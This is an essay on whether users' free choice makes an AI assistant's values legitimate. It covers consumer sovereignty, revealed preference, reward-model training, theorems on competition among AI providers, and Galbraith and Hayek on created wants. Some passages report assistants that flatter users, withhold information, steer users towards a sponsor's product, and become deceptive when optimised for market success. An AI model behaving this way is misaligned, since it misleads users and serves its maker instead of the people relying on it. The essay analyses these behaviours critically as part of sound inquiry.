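# Does user choice make an AI assistant's values legitimate? The dependence effect, adaptive preferences and capabilities

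## Consumer sovereignty and the argument from user choice

Consumer sovereignty is the view that consumers' choices decide, or ought to decide, what an economy produces, because consumers are the best judges of their own good. Economists developed the idea for ordinary goods and services, but people now also choose among AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The company behind an assistant decides which requests it will refuse, how readily it will volunteer unwelcome facts and how much it will flatter. People call such dispositions the assistant's values. Applied to these values, consumer sovereignty implies that if informed users freely choose an assistant, its values are legitimate, and outsiders who dislike them have no complaint to make on the users' behalf.

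Suppose a woman who has written her first novel asks two equally priced AI assistants for an opinion on it. The candid assistant says that the middle third drags and that publishers will probably decline the book. The warm assistant opens with praise for the dialogue and gently mentions the slow middle near the end. She subscribes to the warm one. Her choice shows at least that she took the warm assistant that day, with those two on offer. It may also show that she prefers warmth to candour. Whether warmth is better for her is a separate question, since a writer who hopes to publish might have gained more from the blunt report. Concluding that her choice gave the company the right to build such a gentle assistant requires a further inference.

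### Hutt's definition and the claims that grew around it

The economist William Harold Hutt popularized the term. In *Economists and the Public* (1936), he wrote that the consumer is sovereign as long as he has not, as a citizen, handed over to political institutions the influence he has through his "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". The reviewer for *The Economic Journal* said he could not understand what this meant. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* places the phrase in a longer tradition of comparing buying with voting. The American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that every penny spent in a market carries a right to vote, and Hutt's friend Lionel Robbins compared market bidding to a continuous election.

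The definition contains no claim that buyers know what is good for them. Hutt based his case on liberty. As Desmarais-Tremblay shows, he conceded that other people shape buyers' tastes, and he deplored much of what buyers wanted, but he did not think either fact counted against their power to demand it. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, similarly reads Hutt as giving only passing attention to consumer welfare and caring mainly about who exercises power in a free society.

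In its wider use, "consumer sovereignty" combines the descriptive claim that buyers steer production, because firms that ignore demand lose money, with the normative claim that they ought to steer it. The normative claim appeals to buyers' judgement, on the grounds that nobody judges a buyer's good better than the buyer does. Either claim can be true without the other. A sole supplier may ignore customers who know what is good for them, and competing firms may sell people things that harm them.

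In the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty*, Rothenberg warns that people confuse consumer sovereignty with freedom of choice. Consumer sovereignty concerns the end that an economy serves, while freedom of choice is only a means. A planner could use a questionnaire to find out what consumers want and produce exactly that, with no market at all. Another planner could decide on his own what to make and then let people buy whatever they liked of it. The same difference can arise with AI. If a company polled the public on how candid an assistant should be and trained it to match, it would serve users' wants without offering them a choice. A company that decided this without consulting users and sold the result on a take-it-or-leave-it basis would offer a choice, but with no assurance that any option on sale matched what users wanted.

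### What a choice reveals

Economists infer what people want from what they choose when other options are available, and they call the result a revealed preference. In the simplest construction, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, option X counts as at least as good as option Y for a person if she chooses X from some set that also contains Y. She strictly prefers X if, in addition, she never chooses Y from a set that contains X. If the novelist is offered the warm assistant and the candid one and takes the warm one, her choice reveals that she ranks it at least as high as the candid one. It does not yet reveal a strict preference, because she might take the candid one tomorrow with both still on offer, and she would then count as indifferent.

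Economists therefore add a condition of consistency, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a person chooses X when Y is available, she must not choose Y over X from any other set that contains both. Real choosers break this rule for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is nothing, but takes an apple when the bowl also holds an orange, even though her taste for apples hasn't changed. Something similar could happen with assistants. If a third, brutally harsh assistant came onto the market, the candid one might look like the sensible middle course, and the novelist might switch to it even though neither of the original two had changed.

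The novelist's choice also depends on her beliefs. She may have chosen the warm assistant because she thought it judged novels just as accurately. Her choice then shows what she wanted given that belief, which may be false. Philosophers who hold that preferences are states of mind press this point against the many economists who treat preferences only as patterns in choices. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, takes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen a distinction between two readings of a preference ranking: it may rank options by the benefit a person expects from them, or it may simply represent what she chooses. On the second reading, the novelist's choices show her preferences almost by definition, but it is hard to see why satisfying them should matter morally. Satisfying preferences matters more obviously if they are judgements of benefit, but one subscription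 is thin evidence of what she judges beneficial.

### How an assistant comes to have values

An assistant begins as a language model, which developers train to predict how a piece of text continues. Predicting text well doesn't ensure helpful or decent answers, so developers train the model further, and values enter at this stage in two main ways. The first is a written specification, which some companies call a constitution. In it, the company sets out how the assistant should behave, what it should refuse and which aims come first when they conflict. The second is human ratings. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers use many of these judgments to build a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score higher.

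Many reward models rest on a formula that bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers answer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one. Suppose raters choose a warm answer over a candid one 73 times in 100. The formula then puts the warm answer's score about one point above the candid answer's, and training pushes the assistant towards warmth. The score doesn't record why the raters chose the warm answer. Some may have found it more useful, and others may merely have enjoyed it.

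Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace this practice to revealed preference theory. They annotated 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. They add that current methods treat those preferences as uniform across people and fixed over time. They also describe a shift from human raters to AI models for judging answers. Developers therefore already rely on the economists' contested inference from what people choose to what they want when they build assistants, and the choices may be made by hired raters or other models rather than customers.

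Customers have their own channels, which vary in quality. Subscribing or switching to a rival affects a company's revenue, but either choice reflects a judgement of the whole product. If the novelist had picked the warm assistant for its skill with spreadsheets, her payment would have looked the same. Settings let a user ask for a blunter or gentler manner, within limits that the company sets. A thumbs-up is a judgement on a single answer, similar to a hired rater's, and a company can use it in training. Time spent is harder to interpret, since a long conversation may mean that the user is absorbed or that the assistant keeps failing to solve the problem.

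Rothenberg gives the example of a television viewer who believes that he votes for programmes by watching them. But the sponsor responds to sales of its product, which follow viewing only loosely, so the viewer has less influence over programmes than he supposes. An assistant's user may be in much the same position if the company watches revenue or hours of use and the user cares about something that neither figure measures.

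### Legitimacy, popularity and benefit

An assistant's values are legitimate when they are rightfully in force for the people subject to them. The term comes from political philosophy, where it concerns a ruling organisation's "standing" to exercise authority and power (*Legitimacy*, Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy). Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a reason to apply it to a consumer product such as an AI assistant. The companies that write constitutions and guardrails for widely used models set conditions on what people all over the world can say and find out with them. This is a form of rule-making, and people can reasonably ask what gives a private company the right to do it.

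Popularity does not answer them. Abiri points to social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public kept questioning why a few firms should govern what everyone sees. Benefit does not obviously answer them either. If a company secretly tuned its assistant to steer users towards exercise, their health might improve, but they could still object that nobody had asked them.

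Philosophers disagree about how distinct legitimacy is from benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes Joseph Raz's view that an authority is justified when people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Legitimacy then rests on a certain kind of benefit, which depends on whether people actually comply better and not on whether they like the authority.

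Legitimacy also has a descriptive sense and a normative one. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in its right to rule. Abiri follows this tradition and treats legitimacy as public recognition. In the normative sense, legitimacy is justified standing, and people can be wrong about who has it. The argument from user choice needs the normative sense. If legitimacy were only acceptance, surveys of contented users could establish it, and the origin of their contentment would be irrelevant. Defenders of choice claim that choosing an assistant authorises its values, much as John Locke thought that consent transfers authority to a government. But Locke did not think consent was sufficient. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a government that suspended the natural law would on his view be illegitimate even if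 its subjects had agreed to it.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument from choice runs as follows:

1. Users can choose among assistants and can leave the one they have.
2. Their choices show what they prefer.
3. Those preferences are their own: the seller has not made them, and users have not cut them down to fit the options on offer.
4. Satisfying such preferences makes the assistant's values legitimate for those users.

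Premise 1 has to mean more than that rival products exist. *Buyer Beware* (Arnet 2025), an essay on consumer choice that opens with Google's AI-written search summaries, borrows three conditions from the ethics of medical consent: the chooser must have the capacity to decide, know what she is choosing and act without undue pressure. Some users have no choice to which these conditions could apply. For example, Smart and colleagues mention that the European Parliament provides access to its archives through models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. A historian who consults the archives that way uses an assistant the Parliament picked.

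The closing words of premise 4, "for those users", also limit the argument to users, so it does not affect the claims of third parties. Arnet recounts that after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed on 12 June 2025, Google showed some searchers summaries that misidentified the aircraft as an Airbus. Even if those searchers had freely chosen to rely on the summaries, their choice could not decide anything on behalf of Airbus, whose reputation was at stake.

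Hutt did not need premise 3, because he defended the buyer's power while granting that others shape tastes. But anyone who defends choice on the ground that buyers know best does need it. Rothenberg explains why with an archery metaphor. Advertising may help the arrow find the target, by informing buyers how to get what they want, or it may move the target, by changing what they want. If it mostly changes what they want, he argues, the case for organising production around consumers' wants is much weaker.

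The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar charge against consumer sovereignty, arguing that producers create the wants they then satisfy. Galbraith was writing about advertising and household goods. Applied to assistants, his argument challenges the first half of premise 3, since a company that can shape what its users want cannot then cite their wants as independent approval of its product. Theories of adaptive preferences challenge the second half. People with poor options often come to want no more than those options provide, and a user with nobody else to read her novel may value the warm assistant for that reason, even if no company ever tried to influence her. Sen's objections apply to premises 2 and 4. A person may choose something for reasons other than her own advantage, so her choices are an unsure guide to her preferences. A person whose preferences are fully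 satisfied may also have very little real freedom to live in ways she has reason to value.

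## The case for letting users' choices decide

Objections to user choice carry little weight unless somebody else could choose an assistant's values better. Defenders of user choice doubt that anybody could, and they give four arguments. The anti-paternalist argument is that no outsider has a better claim than the user to judge what is good for her. The knowledge argument is that users' choices carry information that no committee could collect. The neutrality argument is that a market lets people with different values each have the assistant they want. The exit argument is that a bad assistant loses its users.

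### Who else could judge, and what would they know?

If the novelist's liking for the warm assistant does not settle how warm it may be, someone else has to decide, such as the company, a regulator or a panel of experts. Whoever decides will know less about her life than she does, will bear none of the consequences and may have interests of their own. The anti-paternalist argument therefore holds even if she judges badly, as long as no available outsider would judge better. Some defenders don't rely even on that claim. The economist Robert Sugden, for instance, values people's opportunity to choose even when their preferences are unstable.

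Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, applied the argument to AI companions in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, he said that critics who cannot see what people gain from such tools "haven't come up with the framework yet for understanding why" they are valuable. He mentioned people who use Meta's assistant to prepare for a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss. This example supports his argument because an outsider who heard only that people discuss their relationships with a chatbot might pity them, and would be wrong about those who were working up the courage to speak to the person concerned.

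Zuckerberg also appealed to unmet demand. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. Justin McLeod, then the chief executive of the dating app Hinge, objected that AI friends undermine human connection and compared them to fatty food. A defender of choice can reply that adults decide what to eat. But that reply doesn't address a weakness in Zuckerberg's version of the argument. If every popular use proves a value that critics don't yet understand, no pattern of use could count against a product. His figures also measure the desire for friends and don't show whether an AI companion satisfies it, which is what he and McLeod disagree about.

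The knowledge argument is about who has the relevant information, not who is entitled to judge. Even a perfectly benevolent committee wouldn't know that the novelist's blunt sister has already read the manuscript, or that the novelist wrote it for her children and will never send it to a publisher. She can pick the assistant that suits her without explaining any of this, and the company sees the demand. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general form of this argument against central planning. He also replied to Galbraith that a want can be important even if people learned it from others.

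For assistants, the argument is strongest on facts about the user's own circumstances and weaker when she consults an assistant because she cannot check the answer herself. The novelist who asks whether the middle third drags probably cannot tell on her own, so her choice is evidence of how the answers struck her but says very little about whether they were accurate. She may get better evidence later, when publishers reply, and users can share such evidence with one another. They have much less evidence about advice on a marriage or a career, because the results may take years and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

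### Variety and the power to leave

Any official standard of candour or political balance would favour some users' values over others', and a vote would bind the minority to the majority's standard. In a market, a devout user can have an assistant that discusses scripture from within her faith while her atheist neighbour has one that doesn't, and neither has to persuade the other. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also starts from users' disagreement about what it would mean to align an assistant, that is, to make it pursue the right aims. The paper examines when competition can give each user a suitable one.

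Such a market is neutral only among the customers whom companies find worth serving. A small or poor group may get no assistant that fits its values. A defender can reply that a regulator would also have limited time for small groups, and adjusting an existing assistant costs far less than building a new one.

The exit argument requires the least of users. They need only notice that their assistant is failing them and have another to switch to, even if they couldn't describe a good one. A company that doesn't care about its users still has a reason to serve them well if it fears losing them. If everyone gets the same product, a minority of alert customers may even protect the rest, since the company can't keep the alert ones without improving the product for everyone.

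Barnett (2024), in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, predicts that consumer demand and regulation will shape AI systems' values more than developers' own values will, assuming that developers can make the systems do what they intend. He argues that companies usually cater to their customers and that rivals displace those that don't. He concedes that the high cost of training could weaken competition by leaving a few firms in control, and that a government might monopolise development, but he still expects developers' values to play a relatively minor role.

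Barnett's claim describes what will shape AI values and leaves open whether the result will be good or legitimate. His own view of consumer demand is rather bleak. Less than two weeks earlier, in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Barnett (2023) had argued that people would mostly use obedient AI to increase their own consumption. He noted that American households spend only about 3% of their money on gifts and charity, and that most people keep eating meat even though many admit to disliking the suffering it causes. He thought consumers might well accept the suffering of AI systems if systems that could suffer were more productive. He concluded that making AI do what people want could be bad on balance. One can therefore accept his forecast while rejecting the argument from choice.

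Competition may also reward companies for something other than good service. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success made them misaligned. Its introduction lists deceptive product descriptions among the hazards and adds that the public usually suffers the harm. A customer who believes a false description has no reason to leave, so the exit argument works only if users can tell when an assistant is serving them badly.

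### How rivals can serve a user whom none of them wants to serve

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of the exit argument in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They study a single user who faces several AI providers, none of which shares her aims, and prove that under certain conditions competition gives her nearly everything she would get from a perfectly aligned assistant.

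Their main example is a doctor who consults AI models made or sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours better treatment, other things equal, but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose two companies have one drug each, and drug A suits some patients while drug B suits others. The table gives illustrative utilities, scores between 0 and 1 for how much each party values an outcome.

| Patient and prescription | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B | Doctor |
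|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits A, gets A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Suits A, gets B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suits B, gets A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suits B, gets B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Companies A and B each prefer their own drug for every patient, but their biases cancel, so the average of their scores matches the doctor's in every row. The convex hull of the companies' utilities is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. With two companies, the hull is the line segment between their utilities, and here the doctor's utility is the midpoint. The same weights must match the doctor's scores in every row. With more companies the hull is usually larger, so the user's utility is more likely to be in or near it.

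An approximate match is enough. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and U₁ to Uₖ for the utilities of the k providers. The condition is that some fixed weights w₁ to wₖ and some constant c satisfy

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The number ε measures the worst mismatch, and in the table it is zero.

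In the version closest to an ordinary market, each provider first commits to a fixed way of conversing, much as a company trains an assistant before releasing it. The user then compares the assistants and chooses the one that will serve her best on average. Each provider's payoff depends on what she does afterward, whichever assistant she consulted. The model therefore leaves out subscription revenue, and a provider wants her as a user only to influence what she does.

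Suppose that half the doctor's patients suit each drug and that each assistant always recommends its own company's drug, so the recommendations give her no information about which drug suits a patient. If she prescribes drug A to everyone, her average utility is 0.6, company A's is 0.8 and company B's is 0.4. Company B can do better by releasing an honest assistant. The doctor switches to it and matches drugs to patients, which raises both her average and company B's to 0.7. Company A's falls to 0.7, but it cannot win her back with a less useful assistant.

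The general proof follows the same route. An equilibrium is a situation in which no provider gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Imagine an equilibrium in which the user is more than 2ε worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned assistant. Any provider could then offer that assistant and win her custom. Because this is an equilibrium, none of them would gain by doing so, which means that the weighted average of their utilities would not rise either. But that average, up to the constant, stays within ε of her own utility in both situations. She could therefore gain at most 2ε from the switch, which contradicts the starting assumption. Hence, in every equilibrium,

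her utility ≥ her utility with a perfectly aligned assistant − 2ε.

Collina and colleagues prove two further results for a user who consults all the assistants before she acts. The simpler one requires that an aligned assistant could lead her to exactly the best action. The other allows her to learn only roughly how good each action is and to choose imperfectly, as long as she is more likely to choose better actions. But it requires her to report her beliefs honestly, and her information must overlap with the assistants' so that having one makes the other less valuable. Her errors in estimating and choosing also weaken the guarantee slightly. All three results assume that she draws correct conclusions from what she hears and that the providers have reached an equilibrium. The researchers call their analysis highly stylised and note that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings.

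The hull condition fails when providers share a bias. Suppose both drug companies also gain 0.1 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug at all, while she would sometimes do best to advise rest. No weighting of the two can remove a bonus that both receive. The closest fit is off by 0.05, so the guarantee falls by 0.1, which is half the difference between the right drug and the wrong one. AI companies could share a bias in the same way if they all gain when people bring their problems to an assistant instead of a friend.

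The experiments on the hull condition mostly test errors that come from how a prompt is worded. The researchers prompted a language model in 100 ways to rate films as an average viewer would, and compared the results with real viewers' average ratings. The best weighted average had about 71% less squared error than the best single prompt. On 1,000 moral scenarios the reduction was about 52%, although the "human" answers there came from a language model told to answer like an ordinary person. Differently worded prompts tend to err in different directions, so weighting them can cancel some of the error. This is little evidence about commercial incentives that push every provider the same way. In simulated markets with five or six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases she gained significantly when a second provider arrived.

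### Many users, with and without personalisation

The neutrality argument requires a result that covers many users who want different things. In the paper on personalisation, Collina and colleagues derive one from a condition called Weak Market Alignment. First, each provider's utility must divide, at least roughly, into one component for each user, which depends only on what that user does and on the state of the world. A drug company that counts prescriptions fits, but one that cares whether two particular doctors prescribe the same drug does not. Second, each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the providers' components for that user, with no negative weights. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition.

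If providers can offer each user a different policy, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as she would with an assistant that is perfectly aligned with her but uses only the information those providers have in common. This is because a provider can improve its offer to one user without changing its offer to anyone else, so providers compete for each user separately.

The guarantee can fail when every user must get the same policy. Suppose two users must each name the true state out of 11 equally likely ones. A right answer is worth 1 to a user, a wrong answer is worth nothing and abstaining is worth 0.1. Two providers both know the answer. The first gets 1/3 if user 1 is right and 2/3 if user 2 abstains, and the second has the opposite interests. If both stay silent, the users abstain, because a guess would succeed only one time in 11, and each provider gets 2/3. A provider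 that revealed the answer would have to tell both users and would get only 1/3. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personalisation, the first provider would tell user 1 and the second would tell user 2. Competition would then lead both users to the right answer, and each provider would get 1/3 instead of 2/3.

A stricter condition, Strong Market Alignment, can still protect users when they all get the same policy. It requires each provider's utility to be roughly a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with no negative weights, and every user to have positive weight in at least one provider's sum. If a single policy is also best for all users, as full disclosure would be, each user again does nearly as well as with an aligned assistant. Instead of a single best policy, another theorem assumes that one round of conversation adds little value. This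 is enough because a provider can use the first round to ask users who they are.

The guarantee is weaker for users whose interests count for little with every provider, since the possible loss is 2ε divided by the largest weight that any provider gives the user. The researchers estimated these quantities from American opinion surveys, using demographic groups as stand-ins for users and language models as stand-ins for providers. Even with the best single model, 2ε was multiplied by about seven for the worst-covered group. With a mismatch (ε) of 0.05, that group could lose 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models cut the multipliers drastically. The weak condition also fitted some groups worse than others. Among political groups, the very conservative were consistently the hardest to fit. Variety among providers therefore helps people with different values, but it helps some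 more than others.

Personalisation also protects existing users when a newcomer with unusual preferences arrives, because they keep their guarantees if each has her own policy but can lose them if everyone shares one. But the theorem assumes that every user accurately compares the offers made to her. A company that can personalise might learn which customers never compare offers and save its best service for those who do, and alert customers would then no longer protect the rest.

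### The fixed user

In both papers, the user's utility function is fixed before any conversation begins. Talking to an assistant can change the doctor's beliefs about a patient, and therefore what she prescribes, but not how much she values the patient's recovery. The same assumption appears in the result about newcomers, where the providers' utilities change but the original users' do not. The assumption is reasonable for a doctor choosing drugs.

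It is less reasonable for the novelist. Suppose that she at first values a candid report at 0.7 and a warm one at 0.5, and that a month with the warm assistant reverses the two scores. Staying with it loses her 0.2 by her original scores but nothing by her new ones, and she would now turn down a candid rival. The proof uses one utility function to compare what she gets in equilibrium with what an aligned assistant would give her. Once the assistant has changed that function, the theorem gives no way to decide whether the old scores or the new ones measure her good.

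The model therefore assumes the first two premises of the argument from choice and half of the third. The user has several providers to choose from, she always chooses whatever serves her preferences best, and providers cannot alter those preferences. The proof does not need the other half of premise 3, that she has not cut her wants down to fit her options, because the guarantee applies to any utility function, including one shaped by years of poor options. The theorems do not address premise 4, because they concern how well users do and not who has the right to set an assistant's values. Even a fixed preference may be a poor guide to what someone values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common assumption among AI researchers that preferences adequately represent human values.

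The theorems show that users can get what they want even when providers don't share their aims. That is a useful reply to anyone who condemns an assistant merely because its maker is self-interested, but it doesn't help a company whose assistant is accused of creating the preferences it now satisfies.

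## Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, made that accusation against American industry as a whole. He was attacking the belief that a rich country should treat the production of ever more consumer goods as an urgent task. He thought economists defended this belief with two propositions. The first was that as people grow richer, their wants don't become noticeably less urgent, or at least that nobody can show that they do. The second was that wants originate in the consumer's own personality, or that economists don't need to ask where they came from.

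The proposition about urgency seems to conflict with diminishing marginal utility, which economists had accepted since the late nineteenth century. According to this principle, the more a person has of something, the less she gains from a little more of it, which is why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive even though people need water more. This might suggest that extra output matters less in a rich country than in a poor one. Economists avoided this conclusion by applying the principle only to more of the same good at one time. A man who once spent a pay rise on mending a leaking roof may spend the next one on cable television and loafers, and no observation can prove that the loafers please him less than the repair did. Galbraith thought this defied common sense but conceded that he could not refute it, so he attacked the proposition about where wants come from instead.

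Near the end of the book, Galbraith observed that anyone who attacks the public's values and offers his own instead will be accused of arrogance. Defenders of user choice make much the same accusation against outsiders who would set an assistant's values. It has little force against Galbraith's central argument. He asked whether consumers' wants could count in favour of production if production had caused them, and he could ask this without claiming to know better than consumers what they should want.

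### The argument of chapter 11

Galbraith's argument has four steps:

1. The case for producing more consumer goods rests on the urgency of the wants that the goods satisfy.
2. A want can support that case only if the process that satisfies it did not also create it.
3. In an affluent society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies.
4. Satisfying those wants therefore cannot justify the production.

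Galbraith worded step 2 in more than one way. He first required an urgent want to originate with the person who has it, which would rule out any want she learned from her parents or friends. He then added that nobody else must have contrived it for her, and above all that the process of production must not have created it. Soon afterwards he conceded that wants with "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" may still deserve satisfaction. He would hardly have conceded this if he had meant the broadest requirement, so the fairest reading of step 2 is the narrow one: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

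Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to look for the goods, however odd, that will relieve him. But if he bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirs them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". The passion feels the same to him in either case, but if he bred the demons, the goods may leave him no better off than if he had never bred them.

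The man in this story both produces and consumes, so he represents a whole society rather than a customer in a shop. So does Galbraith's squirrel, which runs to keep up with a wheel that its own running turns. Galbraith compares anyone who praises production for satisfying the wants it creates to an onlooker applauding the squirrel.

Galbraith also imagined a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor keeps the wards full by running people over. Here the supplier and the people in need are different, and the example exposes a weakness in Galbraith's wording. He said that created wants cannot be urgent, yet the injured pedestrians need beds urgently, and it would be monstrous to refuse them because the doctor caused their injuries. But the doctor cannot count their recoveries as a benefit he has brought to the town. Galbraith's argument is therefore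 stronger if it is about credit rather than urgency. Satisfying a created want may matter a great deal, but a producer that caused the want cannot claim the whole satisfaction as a gain.

For step 3, Galbraith described a passive and an active way that production creates wants. The passive way is emulation, as when one household buys a new car and the neighbours begin to want one. John Maynard Keynes had separated the needs people feel whatever others have from the needs they satisfy by feeling superior to others. He thought the desire for superiority might be insatiable, because the standard rises with everyone's consumption. Galbraith also cited the economist James Duesenberry, who held that the desire for better goods can become a stronger motive than the needs the goods are supposed to serve.

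In a note to a later edition, Galbraith cited a statistical study by Houthakker and Taylor. They found that for most products, past consumption explained current demand better than price or income did. That result fits Galbraith's theory, but it would also appear if people had lasting tastes that producers did not create.

The active way is advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith wrote that their central function is to create desires that did not exist before. In the 1958 text, he put American spending on advertising in 1956 at about ten billion dollars, and he thought economists could not leave that sum out of their theory of demand. He granted that not all of it went on creating wants. A note in the fortieth-anniversary edition describes want creation as usually a by-product of firms trying to take sales from one another.

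Galbraith took the success of advertising as evidence that the wants it creates are not urgent. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he wants food, so he reasoned that people whom advertisers can persuade must already be far from physical need. But whether people need persuading is a poor general test of how important a want is. People with high blood pressure often feel nothing, and a health campaign may have to persuade them to want a treatment that could save their lives.

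Galbraith stated his conclusion in a cautious form and a bold one. The cautious form is that economists can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one, since their welfare "may be the same". The bold form is that, leaving advertising and salesmanship aside, the last part of a rich country's output has no utility, because nobody would have wanted it. But the advertising did take place, and the people it persuaded may now enjoy what they bought, so the goods may have value to them even if they would have had none without the advertising.

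### Counting a created want

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a group of people has 10 units of want and existing goods meet 8 of them. A seller then creates 5 more units of want. The table shows what happens if the seller meets all 5 of the new units and if it meets only 4.

| Situation | Total wants | Met | Unmet | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the seller arrives | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
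| Seller creates 5 and meets 5 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| Seller creates 5 and meets 4 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 80% |

If the seller meets all 5 new wants, unmet want stays at 2 while satisfied want rises by 5. Someone who measures welfare by how much people lack will conclude that the seller has done them no good, while someone who measures it by how much satisfaction they get will conclude that it has done them a lot of good. If the seller meets only 4, the measures diverge further: satisfied want rises by 4, unmet want rises by 1 and the share of wants satisfied is unchanged. We cannot tell from people's choices which column to use, because all three describe the same purchases.

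Neither measure is right for every want. Suppose an advertisement makes a man anxious about his breath and then sells him a mouthwash. He has paid to get back to where he was, and the unmet column describes his situation well. Now suppose a free concert gives his sister a love of the cello, and she buys tickets for years afterwards. She did not miss the cello before, but it would be strange to say that she gained nothing by satisfying a want the concert created. Galbraith's demons are like the anxiety about breath. His argument is persuasive to the extent that the wants an economy creates are like this, and he does not estimate how many are.

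Suppose the effort spent on creating and meeting the 5 new wants could instead have met the 2 original wants that were unmet. There would then have been 10 wants, all met. This was Galbraith's practical complaint about the United States, where advertising stimulated demand for private goods, while schools, parks and street cleaning had nothing comparable to promote them and went short of money. Someone who counts only satisfied wants would still prefer 13 to 10, so the complaint depends on giving older or more basic wants some priority, or on counting unmet wants.

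### Hayek on literature

Hayek replied to Galbraith in the *Southern Economic Journal* with *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* calls Hayek's objection the most fundamental criticism of Galbraith's argument. Hayek accepted part of step 3. He thought that people's innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant, because that would make the whole of human culture unimportant.

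Hayek's main example is literature. People did not want novels until some had been written, and Hayek recognized that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope had not arisen spontaneously. Schools try to instil such tastes in children and sometimes employ writers to help. Galbraith's description fits this case, because the process that satisfies the want for literature also creates it, yet hardly anyone would conclude that books are worthless.

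The example is a clear counterexample to the requirement that an urgent want be original with the person who has it. It also counts against the narrow reading of step 2. Unless novels add nothing to welfare, which is very hard to believe, some created wants are worth creating. If so, we cannot conclude that production is pointless just because it creates a want.

Hayek's reply still leaves a problem for consumer sovereignty. His example of literature persuades because his readers already believe that literature enriches people's lives, and he himself counts the arts among humanity's highest products. A mouthwash seller can give the same account of where customers' wants come from, but nobody would defend mouthwash as a cultural achievement. To distinguish the two cases, a defender of consumer sovereignty has to say something about what novels and mouthwash do for people, and that means judging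 consumers' wants rather than treating them as the final standard.

Hayek also thought that critics exaggerated the influence of keeping up with the Joneses. He recalled Europeans who went without enough food so that they could dress respectably. Their choice may have been misguided, but it did not show that they had more income than they could use well, because people who spend foolishly on status may still have important needs they cannot meet. This is a good reply to the claim that rich societies have run out of important private wants, but it does not show that the spending on status made people better off.

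Galbraith's defenders can accept that created wants are sometimes important and still use his theory to argue for redistribution. The economist Arthur Pigou had argued that moving income from rich to poor raises total welfare, because a poor person gets more satisfaction from the money. Critics, including Lionel Robbins, objected that no observation can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The dependence effect suggests a version of Pigou's argument that doesn't need this comparison. Suppose a rich woman would spend her next pay rise entirely on things she would come to want only because she and her neighbours had started buying them. If the money went to a poor family instead, the family could meet wants it already has, and she would have no more unmet wants than before. The argument can allow that her desire for a larger car would have been important, because she would not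 have had that desire without the pay rise.

This defence has weaknesses. A real transfer would probably also deprive the rich woman of something she wanted independently, which would again require some comparison between her and the family. If the transfer happens only after she has acquired the new wants, it also leaves her with wants she cannot meet. In the illustration, taking away the seller's 5 goods at that stage would raise unmet want from 2 to 7. The dependence effect is therefore a better reason for not creating a want than for refusing to satisfy it once it exists. Finally, the defence relies on the unmet column of the table, so anyone who thinks the satisfied column is the right measure will not accept it.

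### Hayek on the power of producers

Galbraith had written that wants depend on production and are its fruits. Hayek also thought these phrases hinted at a claim Galbraith never established, that producers determine what consumers want. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its rivals, and consumers also pay attention to what their neighbours buy. Producers' joint but uncoordinated efforts are only one element of the environment that shapes people's tastes. Hayek even said that if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon offset the harm.

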